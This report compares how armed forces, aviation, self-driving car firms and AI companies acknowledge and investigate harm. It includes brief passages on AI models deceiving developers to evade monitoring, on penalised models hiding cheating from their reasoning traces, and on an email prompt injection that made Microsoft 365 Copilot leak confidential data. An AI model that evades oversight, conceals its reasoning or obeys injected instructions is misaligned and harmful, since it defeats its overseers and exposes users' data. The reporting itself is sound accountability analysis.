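# Acknowledging and investigating harm caused by autonomous systems: armed forces, aviation, self-driving cars and AI companies

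## What it means to acknowledge, report and investigate harm

When a machine that acts with little human direction hurts someone, the organisation running it has to decide whether to admit what happened, whom to tell, who should investigate the cause and how much to make public. Armed forces, airlines, self-driving car companies and AI developers all face these decisions. The law settles most of them in some fields, but in others the operator has wide discretion and often holds the only records.

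An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools (such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account) so that they can carry out long series of actions on computers. Autonomy comes in degrees. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, distinguishes between assistance features, where the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged", and systems that do all the driving with nobody ready to take over. Most military strikes are closer to assisted driving, because people pick the target and approve the attack, sometimes with software's help. Airliners also have pilots. Military and aviation practice is still relevant because people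 in both fields have long had to account for deaths that nobody intended.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a robot leaves its permitted streets, that is an incident even if nobody is hurt. Stopping just short of a child is a near miss, even if the robot followed every rule. Legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's AI Act requires reporting only for harm that has actually occurred. SB 53, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, also covers some events with no victim, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that evades its monitors but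 does no damage could therefore be reportable under SB 53 but not under the AI Act.

### Five acts that can come apart

"Coming clean" covers at least five acts. An operator detects a harm when it learns that one has occurred. It acknowledges the harm by stating that its system or its forces caused it, reports it by giving an authority an account of the event, and investigates it by working out why it happened. It publishes the findings by making them available for anyone to read. "Disclosure" is a looser term that can mean informing victims, regulators, peers or the public, so the statement that a company "disclosed" an incident is of little use without knowing who was informed.

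In an invented case, a delivery robot rolls out of a driveway at dusk and knocks a cyclist off her bicycle, breaking her wrist. The robot logs a jolt, waits four seconds and continues its delivery.

If the company's software records the jolt as a bump against the kerb, the company may never learn of the harm, even though the cyclist knows about it. Automated monitoring does miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If an engineer instead watches the video the next morning, understands exactly what happened and tells nobody outside the company, the company has only detected the harm.

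Suppose instead that the company writes to the cyclist, says that its robot hit her, and pays for the wrist and the bicycle. It has acknowledged the harm, and she may be content with that, but nobody has reported the collision to a regulator or investigated why the robot pulled out. An operator can also pay without admitting that it caused the harm or that it was at fault, which are separate admissions. The US Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), for example, describes the payments it can make when its forces kill or injure civilians as "not an admission of wrongdoing".

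An organisation can report harm to an authority without conceding anything. Under the NHTSA order, a company must report a qualifying crash on the strength of an allegation, whether or not it has verified the facts, and it can still dispute the allegation in court. If a self-driving car had struck the same cyclist, the company would have to report the crash within five days. Our robot's operator may not have to file a report, because the order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads and the robot was built for pavements.

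The company could also investigate properly and keep the result to itself. Its engineers replay the sensor data, find that low sun washed out the camera image, and send a fix to every robot overnight. This makes other cyclists in the city safer, but the injured cyclist never learns why she fell, and a rival firm with the same camera keeps the same flaw. The company could also publish the incident without understanding it. Its annual safety page might list "minor contact events: 14", counting her wrist injury among them, without giving any causes.

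Technical writing on AI incidents leaves out acknowledgement more easily than reporting or investigation. Sidhu and colleagues cover definitions, classification, monitoring, reporting and analysis, but include no stage for telling the injured person. The US Department of War's instruction on civilian harm lists six purposes for an assessment, one of which is to enable "acknowledgements and other appropriate responses" to the civilians harmed. Listing that purpose does not ensure that commanders make the acknowledgements.

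### Finding the cause and finding the culprit

A safety investigation aims only to find causes and prevent a repeat, while a liability investigation aims to decide who broke a rule, who pays or who is punished. After the cyclist's fall, a safety investigator wants to know why the software failed to register a bicycle at dusk, whether other robots share the fault and how to fix it. A liability investigator wants to know whether the company took the care it owed her. A safety investigation can therefore succeed without finding anyone at fault, and a liability investigation can correctly decide that the company must pay without leading to any change in the robots.

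Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN civil aviation agency's standard for investigating accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

The usual argument for separation is that a technician who expects her words to reach a prosecutor will say less. Companies respond to the same pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insurance for AI agents, describes how organisations bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and how spending on lawyers may seem more worthwhile than spending on safety engineers. It cites evidence of this from cyber-attack insurance and argues that there is no reason AI should be exempt. The rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (2021), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, address this problem. Companies may lend technical staff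 to an investigation, but these representatives may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers.

Someone establishing liability can stop after finding a breach serious enough to decide the case, but someone trying to prevent a repeat has to keep examining everything that contributed, including the camera, the test programme, the delivery schedule and factors for which no one deserves blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what groups of AI agents do, describes an established method of accident analysis for finding out why and how an accident happened, rather than who was responsible.

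If the regulator that allowed the robot onto pavements also investigates the collision, it may have to find fault with its own decision. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators keeps operators from suppressing incident reports and regulators from politicising them.

*AUDITA* argues that a single trustworthy record can serve both a blame-free analysis and the courts and insurers that need to know who did what. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors of self-driving incidents may not express an opinion on liability, but they may make findings from which a reader could infer it, such as that the company had logged the low-sun fault in March. Protection from liability gives companies less reason to look for faults, since they no longer risk having to pay damages. *Underwriting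 the Agent Economy* favours clearer liability rules but warns against blanket immunity in exchange for passing a certification. On this reading, safety and liability inquiries can share the same facts, but they need separate purposes, separate staff and separate rules on how others may use what witnesses tell them.

### What autonomy changes

After an ordinary collision, the police can start by asking the driver what she saw and what she was trying to do, though her answer may be false. The company operating a self-driving car can't give them a similar answer. It can truthfully say that it never intended to hurt a cyclist, but that is true of nearly every accident and doesn't settle whether the company should have expected this one.

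AI agents built on language models produce something like testimony in the form of a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before acting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep these traces for investigators, because a trace can expose a false assumption or a plan to cheat. It also cautions that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Research it cites found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. If a company has only the trace as evidence, its statement that an agent "misunderstood the instructions" is a hypothesis. An honest early acknowledgement may have to say what the system did without giving a reason.

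Getting the records is a bigger obstacle. Ezell and colleagues argue that to explain an agent's action, an investigator needs logs of each component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent used. Developers and the companies deploying the agent hold most of this information, and public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, contain almost none of it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no data to be kept. A user who discovers the damage six weeks later may therefore find that the logs have been deleted. An airline, by contrast, must keep every record of an accident until the safety board says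 it no longer has to.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it, and public notices described it. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from those notices why Copilot had followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two problems would need different fixes, and without the logs nobody outside Microsoft could check whether the company had made the right one.

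An autonomous system may also not repeat the behaviour that caused harm. An investigator can examine a broken gearbox on a bench, but to rerun an agent's failure she needs the exact version of the model, its runtime settings (including those that control how much its output varies between runs), the surrounding code, and the web pages and tools as they were that day. If the delivery company updates its software the morning after the collision, investigators can test the version that hit the cyclist only if someone kept a copy.

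Full access to a system does not guarantee that investigators can explain what went wrong. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the model, its training history and strong reasons to find the cause. In its published account, which Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined.

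Even counting incidents gets harder. If one model makes the same mistake in ten thousand separate deployments, that could count as one incident or ten thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsolved. Publishing the evidence is also difficult, because an agent's logs contain what its users typed.

### Four fields compared

The rules below are American, with the EU's deadlines added for AI companies. The military row covers all strikes because the department's casualty tables give the date, place and type of operation but have no column for whether software helped choose the target. The rules for AI companies are the newest and least settled. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the contents of SB 53 incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The California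 Legislature provided civil penalties for companies that fail to comply, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is less clear what a properly filed report leads to. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

| Field | Who must report | Who investigates | What the public sees | What can follow | Source |
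|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | The Secretary of Defense, to Congress, every year | The military command, using people not directly involved; a command investigation may examine suspected misconduct | Date, place and toll of cases in which the military finds civilian casualties "more likely than not" | Acknowledgement, medical care or payment, none of which the law requires; changes in procedure | Department of War |
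| Aviation | The aircraft's operator, within 10 days of an accident | The safety board, with technical staff from the companies involved | Facts, probable cause and safety recommendations | Changes in response to recommendations; other agencies and courts deal with enforcement and liability | National Transportation Safety Board |
| Self-driving cars | Manufacturers and operators named in the federal order: within 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | The road-safety regulator, if it looks for a defect; the safety board in some cases | Crash reports, although companies may ask to withhold three items, including the narrative | Recall; penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports | NHTSA |
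| AI companies | California: frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. EU: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually the company itself | California: no reports through records requests; a state summary from 2027 | California: civil penalties for non-compliance; other consequences unclear | Sidhu and colleagues; CalMatters; California Legislature |

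Rules like these leave two questions open. One is which practices produce learning, meaning a change in design or practice after an incident that makes similar incidents rarer or less severe. Short deadlines, public crash data and protection for witnesses could all plausibly help, but only accident records can show whether fewer people get hurt.

The other question is what happens to accountability when an operator calls a harm an unforeseeable error. The claim is sometimes true, but it is easy to make about an autonomous system because no person chose the particular action and the operator holds most of the evidence about what it knew beforehand. If authorities accept the claim too readily, nobody answers for the cyclist's broken wrist, but if they never accept it, the company's engineers have a reason to stop writing down their concerns.

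## Acknowledging harm: how armed forces count civilian casualties

A death has to be acknowledged before anyone can debate whether it was an honest mistake. The US military has a written procedure for deciding when to acknowledge that it harmed civilians, and Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 requires the Pentagon to report the results to Congress every year. As far as is publicly known, people chose the targets and approved the attacks in all the cases below. Software helped to find targets in one set of strikes, in February 2024, and may have done so in others.

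### From allegation to annual report

A case opens when a military command receives a claim of harm, which may come from an aircrew, a news story, a social media post, an aid group or a private individual. A small team called a civilian harm assessment cell checks whether the claim gives a date, time and place, some indication that people died or were hurt, and some reason to think US forces were responsible. If a detail is missing, the cell is supposed to ask the source for it where feasible.

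The cell, or a unit working with it, then compares the claim with records of US operations. The search has to cover a wide enough area and period to find a strike that a witness placed on the wrong night or in the next village. If nothing matches, the unit can recommend that the command drop the case. A claim about a strike that nobody logged properly could therefore fail at this stage, however good the other evidence is.

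Claims that match an operation go to assessors who had no direct part in it. They decide whether it is more likely than not that US forces harmed civilians. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, says this test is met when there is reason to believe that a US operation harmed civilians and no greater reason to believe that it did not. A claim with little evidence can therefore meet the test if the evidence against it is no stronger. A commander then approves the assessment, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation, and approved cases go into the annual report.

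Armed forces can reopen a case when they receive new information. After a strike near El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command acknowledged that it had killed a woman and a child. Civil society groups later sent it more information, and the command re-examined the strike footage using new methods and interviewed more people. In 2025 it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

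The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 reached Congress in August 2026, months late according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Jack Reed's office. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three US air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, during a campaign against the Houthi movement. The Pentagon had admitted to two deaths and two injuries for 2024 (Singh and Ali, *US military operations killed 153 civilians*, Reuters, 2026).

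### Why the counts differ

Airwars, a British group that logs reports of civilian harm from air strikes, counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the same Yemen campaign, which ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Its larger figure of at least 258 covers 2002 until the campaign began, according to Middle East Eye's *Unprecedented civilian death toll* (2025). The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 deaths in the campaign, and Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208. The three independent totals exceed the Pentagon's by 55 to 85 deaths.

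Much of that gap probably exists because the Pentagon hasn't finished assessing all the strikes. On 1 February 2026 the responsible command, US Central Command, was still assessing 15 other Yemen incidents, none of which count towards the 153. When Airwars and the Pentagon have both counted the same strike, their figures can agree closely. On 28 April 2025 US aircraft hit a detention centre in Saada that mainly held African migrants. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen*, a database of individual incidents, lists 68 dead and at least 47 injured, and the Pentagon's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured.

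The night before, according to the same database, alleged US strikes on four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children. The Pentagon has no entry for that night, but Thaqban may be one of the 15 open cases, which it does not name. The gap could close if Central Command eventually confirms most of those cases, but if it rejects them, there will be a dispute about what happened.

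The official figures are also inconsistent. The paragraph below the Pentagon's table swaps the killed and injured figures for Saada, giving 47 killed and 68 injured, which would make the year's totals 132 dead and 264 injured. The paragraph is probably wrong, since the table agrees with Airwars, but an error of 21 deaths in a list of three strikes suggests that the figures may not have been checked carefully.

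The standard of proof affects the count because each case is either counted in full or not at all. If the evidence of civilian deaths falls just short of "more likely than not", the strike adds nothing to the count, even if the assessors thought it quite possible that civilians had died. Airwars grades its cases instead. Local sources alleged that US action killed between 542 and 828 civilians in Yemen across all the years Airwars covers. Airwars rates the reporting as fair, or has US confirmation, for 443 to 642 of these deaths, and classes the rest as weak or contested. Moving the threshold can therefore change the minimum by about a hundred deaths on the same evidence. When Airwars compiled these totals, before the August 2026 report, the US had confirmed 13 deaths.

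Even so, "more likely than not" is a fairly low standard, and I would not expect it alone to explain the difference between 13 and 443.

 The evidence that reaches the assessors matters more.

For the three Yemen strikes, nobody from the military visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested. The assessors used US intelligence, imagery and open sources. Aerial footage can show a building collapse without showing who was inside. The military has sometimes investigated much more thoroughly where it had access. It used site visits and witness interviews to assess a ground raid at Al Baghdadi in Iraq in January 2018. It found that the operation had killed eight civilians and injured 14, a finding that appeared in the report eight years after the raid.

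The Pentagon fairly argues that outside groups often rely on media reports that can be incomplete or wrong, and that they cannot see its planning data and intelligence. But survivors know things that planning data does not contain, and the military has rarely asked them. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), at a workshop in November 2024 Central Command presented its first interview, under the reforms that began in 2022, with a person harmed by US operations.

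The definition of a civilian can remove deaths from the count. The Pentagon's policy is to count only civilians who are "protected as such", which leaves out people who lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. Its 2025 report therefore lists no civilian casualties from US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) puts the deaths in those attacks at more than 120 in 2025 and describes the victims as civilians, while the Trump administration calls them "narcoterrorists". Adding these deaths would raise the year's total from 153 to more than 270. Both sides accept that the people on the boats died but disagree about whether they were civilians, which better footage of the strikes would not settle.

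Comparing campaigns by deaths per strike is no easier, since sources disagree about the number of strikes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on the Brown research, gives 930 US air strikes in Yemen between December 2023 and January 2025. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 in the 2025 campaign and found that this was more than in the whole of the earlier campaign. The two sources presumably define a strike differently.

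### The 2022 reforms and the cuts of 2025

Doubts about the military's assessments go back well before Yemen. The New York Times (2021), in its *Civilian Casualty Files*, used hidden Pentagon records to describe patterns of failure in US air strikes. In July 2016, special operations forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas outside Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had instead hit houses where farming families were sheltering for the night, far from the front line, and killed more than 120 villagers.

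At Tokhar, the mistake about the target also made the casualty count wrong. A unit that believes a house is a staging area will tend to record the people inside as fighters, leaving no civilian deaths in its files to assess. Only information from outside the unit is likely to correct this. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 that Central Command's casualty records were inconsistent and might contain errors and omissions, which made it harder for the command to draw lessons from them.

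In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The plan put assessment staff in the commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them. It also called for a shared database of incidents and for "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets before strikes. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict.

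The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the plan had some problems before anyone cut it. Hiring was slow. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and its tool for tracking progress held incomplete and inaccurate data. Users who tested the database found it unusable. Still, by February 2025 the department had at least partly completed every objective.

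That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply shrinking the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction that governs assessments. As of April 2026 the secretary of war had not announced a decision, but offices had acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and the Center's staff fell from about 40 to nine. By the deadline the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives. The Joint Staff disputes this and says the first objective, setting up the steering committee, was complete by December 2024.

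The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security goes further and calls this a finding of violation. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was already obeying the law because it had appointed the senior official the statute calls for and the Center still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan and wanted the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general answered that having the official and the Center in place is not enough, because the law gives them specific work to do. That seems right based on the statute as the inspector general quotes it, which says the official must "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" the policy. The recommendation was still unresolved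 when the evaluation came out in May 2026.

The cuts reduced Central Command's civilian harm team, which counts casualties, from about ten people to one, according to Just Security and The Intercept. In May 2026 the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and had matched only one strike, on a school in Minab, to US forces. A weekend is very little time to look into that many reports, given that looking into the raid at Al Baghdadi took years.

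The cuts probably also slowed work on the 15 open Yemen cases, but the military was already slow when it had more staff, and nobody has published figures on who was working on Yemen. It is even harder to say whether the plan would have saved lives. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set measures of the plan's effect, but the Pentagon did not agree to do so. The Center completed a study of lessons from the Yemen campaign in 2025, but it is classified.

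### A death acknowledged without the machine

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the command had used computer vision software, which picks out objects in images, to look for possible threats. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches satellite pictures, video and radar for targets, but people still decided what to attack.

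The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His family said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. In January 2025 the Air Force chief of staff signed a condolence letter to his brother. The letter contained nothing about the circumstances of the strike.

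When the investigators asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if "no indication" means that nobody kept a record that could have indicated the use of AI.

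The US has acknowledged the death but not any part a machine played in it. Evidence that Maven was involved would not prove that it made a mistake. The software may have flagged the wrong car, or it may have flagged the right one and a person may have failed to notice a student standing beside it. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, but a general accuracy rate cannot establish what went wrong on a particular night.

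The existing procedure is unlikely to answer the question. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets, although one stated purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of harm. Keeping the necessary record looks feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed on the product when it was added to the strike file, an assessor could at least tell whether software had helped to select the car.

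### What a condolence payment admits

Al-Rawi's brother told Airwars that the family received no money from the US military. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them the equivalent of £141 towards repairs to their house. US commanders may make an *ex gratia* payment, one they do not legally owe, when their forces kill or injure a civilian or damage property.

The Pentagon treats these payments as expressions of sympathy that can also support a mission, and denies that they are compensation for a loss or an admission of wrongdoing. But Congress authorised the money for harm "incident to the use of force" by US troops, so a commander who offers it has in practice accepted that US force did the damage. The family still does not learn whether the strike was lawful or careless.

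In Yemen, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted the deaths but determined for each of the three strikes that a payment was not appropriate. It published no reason, though the difficulty of getting money to families in Houthi territory may be part of it. The entries also contain nothing about contacting the families. *Reports of Pentagon Admitting Killing and Injuring Dozens of Civilians in Yemen* (2026), by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, called attention to the victims' right to redress. The group was responding to news agency stories about a document addressed to Congress.

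The Pentagon was also slow to admit the deaths. Central Command said that the strike on the Ras Isa fuel port on 17 April 2025 "was not intended to harm the people of Yemen", according to the Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026). The Pentagon took almost 16 months to tell Congress that the strike had killed 80 civilians.

### Britain's single admitted death

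Britain has admitted far less harm. In eight years of operations against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, its aircraft dropped more than 4,300 munitions and, by the Ministry of Defence's estimate, killed more than 4,000 militants. According to Airwars, the government accepts that it killed one civilian, in a strike on 26 March 2018.

A figure that low could reflect unusual care, or it could mean that nobody was looking for casualties. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* concludes that Britain has no system for tracking or investigating civilian casualties, and that a minister can reject an allegation before publication. It also found that the US had gone backwards in 2025 on almost every measure, while the Netherlands had set up public reporting and begun to investigate allegations. A US commander can also decline to approve an assessment,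 but the Pentagon has at least published the test that assessors must apply.

Airwars went to a tribunal to obtain the documents on the one civilian death Britain has admitted, and lost. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that the judges still found that the lack of any published procedure could undermine public confidence.

In December 2025 the defence minister Al Carns told Parliament that an external review had confirmed the UK Ministry of Defence's approach as effective in current conditions and fully compliant with international humanitarian law (Carns, 2025, *Armed Conflict*). He apparently meant an independent study of the ministry's civilian harm policy, which it had received the month before. The ministry released a summary in April 2026. *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (UK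 Ministry of Defence, 2026) stresses that binding policy and legal oversight already protect civilians. But Airwars (2026) concluded from the same summary that adequate systems to track, investigate and respond to harm were missing, disused or unfit for a larger war. The study recommended new procedures for tracking and investigating harm, and restoring the mechanisms for making amends to victims. The ministry will not publish the full study, so outsiders cannot check how well the minister's answer matched what the reviewers had told him.

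## Reporting in full: crash reports from self-driving cars

A company that runs self-driving cars in the United States has less discretion than a British minister, who can reject an allegation of civilian harm before the public hears of it. Since 2021 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The duty has a trigger, a deadline, a list of required contents and a penalty for falling short. The contents are the hardest part to enforce, because a regulator can easily tell when a report is late but may not notice missing information.

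### What the order requires

A crash counts if it happens on a public road and the automated system was engaged during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. That window stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the software handed back control just before impact.

The company must report a fully automated car's crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report a milder crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or crashed on its own. If another driver bumps a robotaxi at a red light and causes $600 of damage, with no injury or tow, the company need not report it.

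Until June 2025, companies had one day to report any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and then had to file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in 2026 to renew the order, explain that the agency relaxed the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up, and most companies contacted it about the worst crashes anyway. NHTSA also dropped the automatic tenth-day update, so a company now has to update a serious report only when it learns something materially new about one of nine listed items. The agency received 14 comments on the renewal, many proposing changes, and kept the order as it was.

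Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within its "operational design domain" (the conditions it was built to drive in), and the written narrative of the crash. In the narrative, the company has to bracket the words it wants hidden, and the agency can refuse to hide them. NHTSA intends to publish everything else. But an outsider would need these three items to work out whether the software was at fault, so a heavily redacted report may show little more than that a crash took place.

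Penalties build up daily, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the current rate, one deficient report left uncorrected for 30 days could cost a company about $836,000.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red light, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Unlike the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it had nobody at the wheel, so its software alone controlled what it did next. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the woman underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

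Much of what is publicly known about Cruise's response comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but none of the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also the firm's client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

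At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. While preparing for a call with NHTSA, the company's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it, but planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

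On the call, the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had its own briefing about half an hour later and didn't learn of the dragging either. Its officials later insisted that they had not seen the full video. Cruise's staff remembered playing the full video, and a forensic review could not establish which video they had shown.

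The video worked that afternoon, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched it as many as six times. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath and were told that it had. Cruise had taken the same approach with all of these officials, so what each group learned depended largely on whether the internet connection worked and whether anyone asked about the car's movement.

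### False, incomplete and misleading

Cruise told reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The press team drafted this line shortly after midnight, before it knew that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Its senior members learned of the dragging by early morning, but the team kept giving reporters the line into the afternoon, and several news outlets published it. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The federal order does not cover statements to reporters.

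Cruise's written report to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended with the collision. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the report and sent the draft to two company lawyers who did know about it. Someone changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody raised the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that he had none, meaning only on her condition, and the paralegal filed a report stating that there were "no updates". Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the order on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

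The company already had the crucial fact when it filed the first report, so a longer deadline would not have solved this. The current five-day limit might have given the paralegal time to find out, but companies no longer have to file the ten-day report, which gave them a second chance, at a fixed time, to correct their account.

Cruise's reply to the Public Utilities Commission on 19 October is harder to classify. The company wrote that after the impact the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe stop, by pulling out of the lane. This was true, and the attached full video showed the dragging, so the reply as a whole contained the essential facts. But someone who read only the text would think the car had simply moved out of the way of traffic.

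Similarly, on the NHTSA call, either an official or Cruise's presenter (accounts differ) said that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a person under it, and the other apparently agreed. They were probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with a person under it.

NHTSA had the full video about an hour before it received the written report, and a company determined to hide the dragging probably would not have sent the footage. But Cruise should not have left officials to find the worst fact themselves, especially when the written summary gave them no reason to look for it. The local officials noticed the dragging, but they had a working video and a presenter to question.

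### What the omission cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. The department said this failure had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Three days later, it paused driverless operations everywhere.

The fines came later and were modest. Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission eventually set the penalty at $112,500. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for the deficient reports. It also had to report regularly on its software updates and its cars' traffic violations and mileage.

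In November 2024 federal prosecutors added a $500,000 criminal fine, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record because its report left out post-crash details that the form specifically required, which made the whole account inaccurate. They agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise carried out a safety compliance programme.

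Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. Companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove that the lawyers were wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat a report written for the company as conclusive about the company's motives.

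### Why crash counts need miles

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year from companies with fully automated cars. Readers can't tell from that total whether the cars are safe, because NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drove.

Suppose one company reports 60 crashes in a year and another reports 12. The second looks safer. But if the first company's cars drove 30 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the rates are:

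- First company: 60 ÷ 30 = 2 crashes per million miles
- Second company: 12 ÷ 2 = 6 crashes per million miles

The second company's cars crash three times as often per mile. Even this comparison is fair only if both fleets drive on similar roads and both companies report the same kinds of crash.

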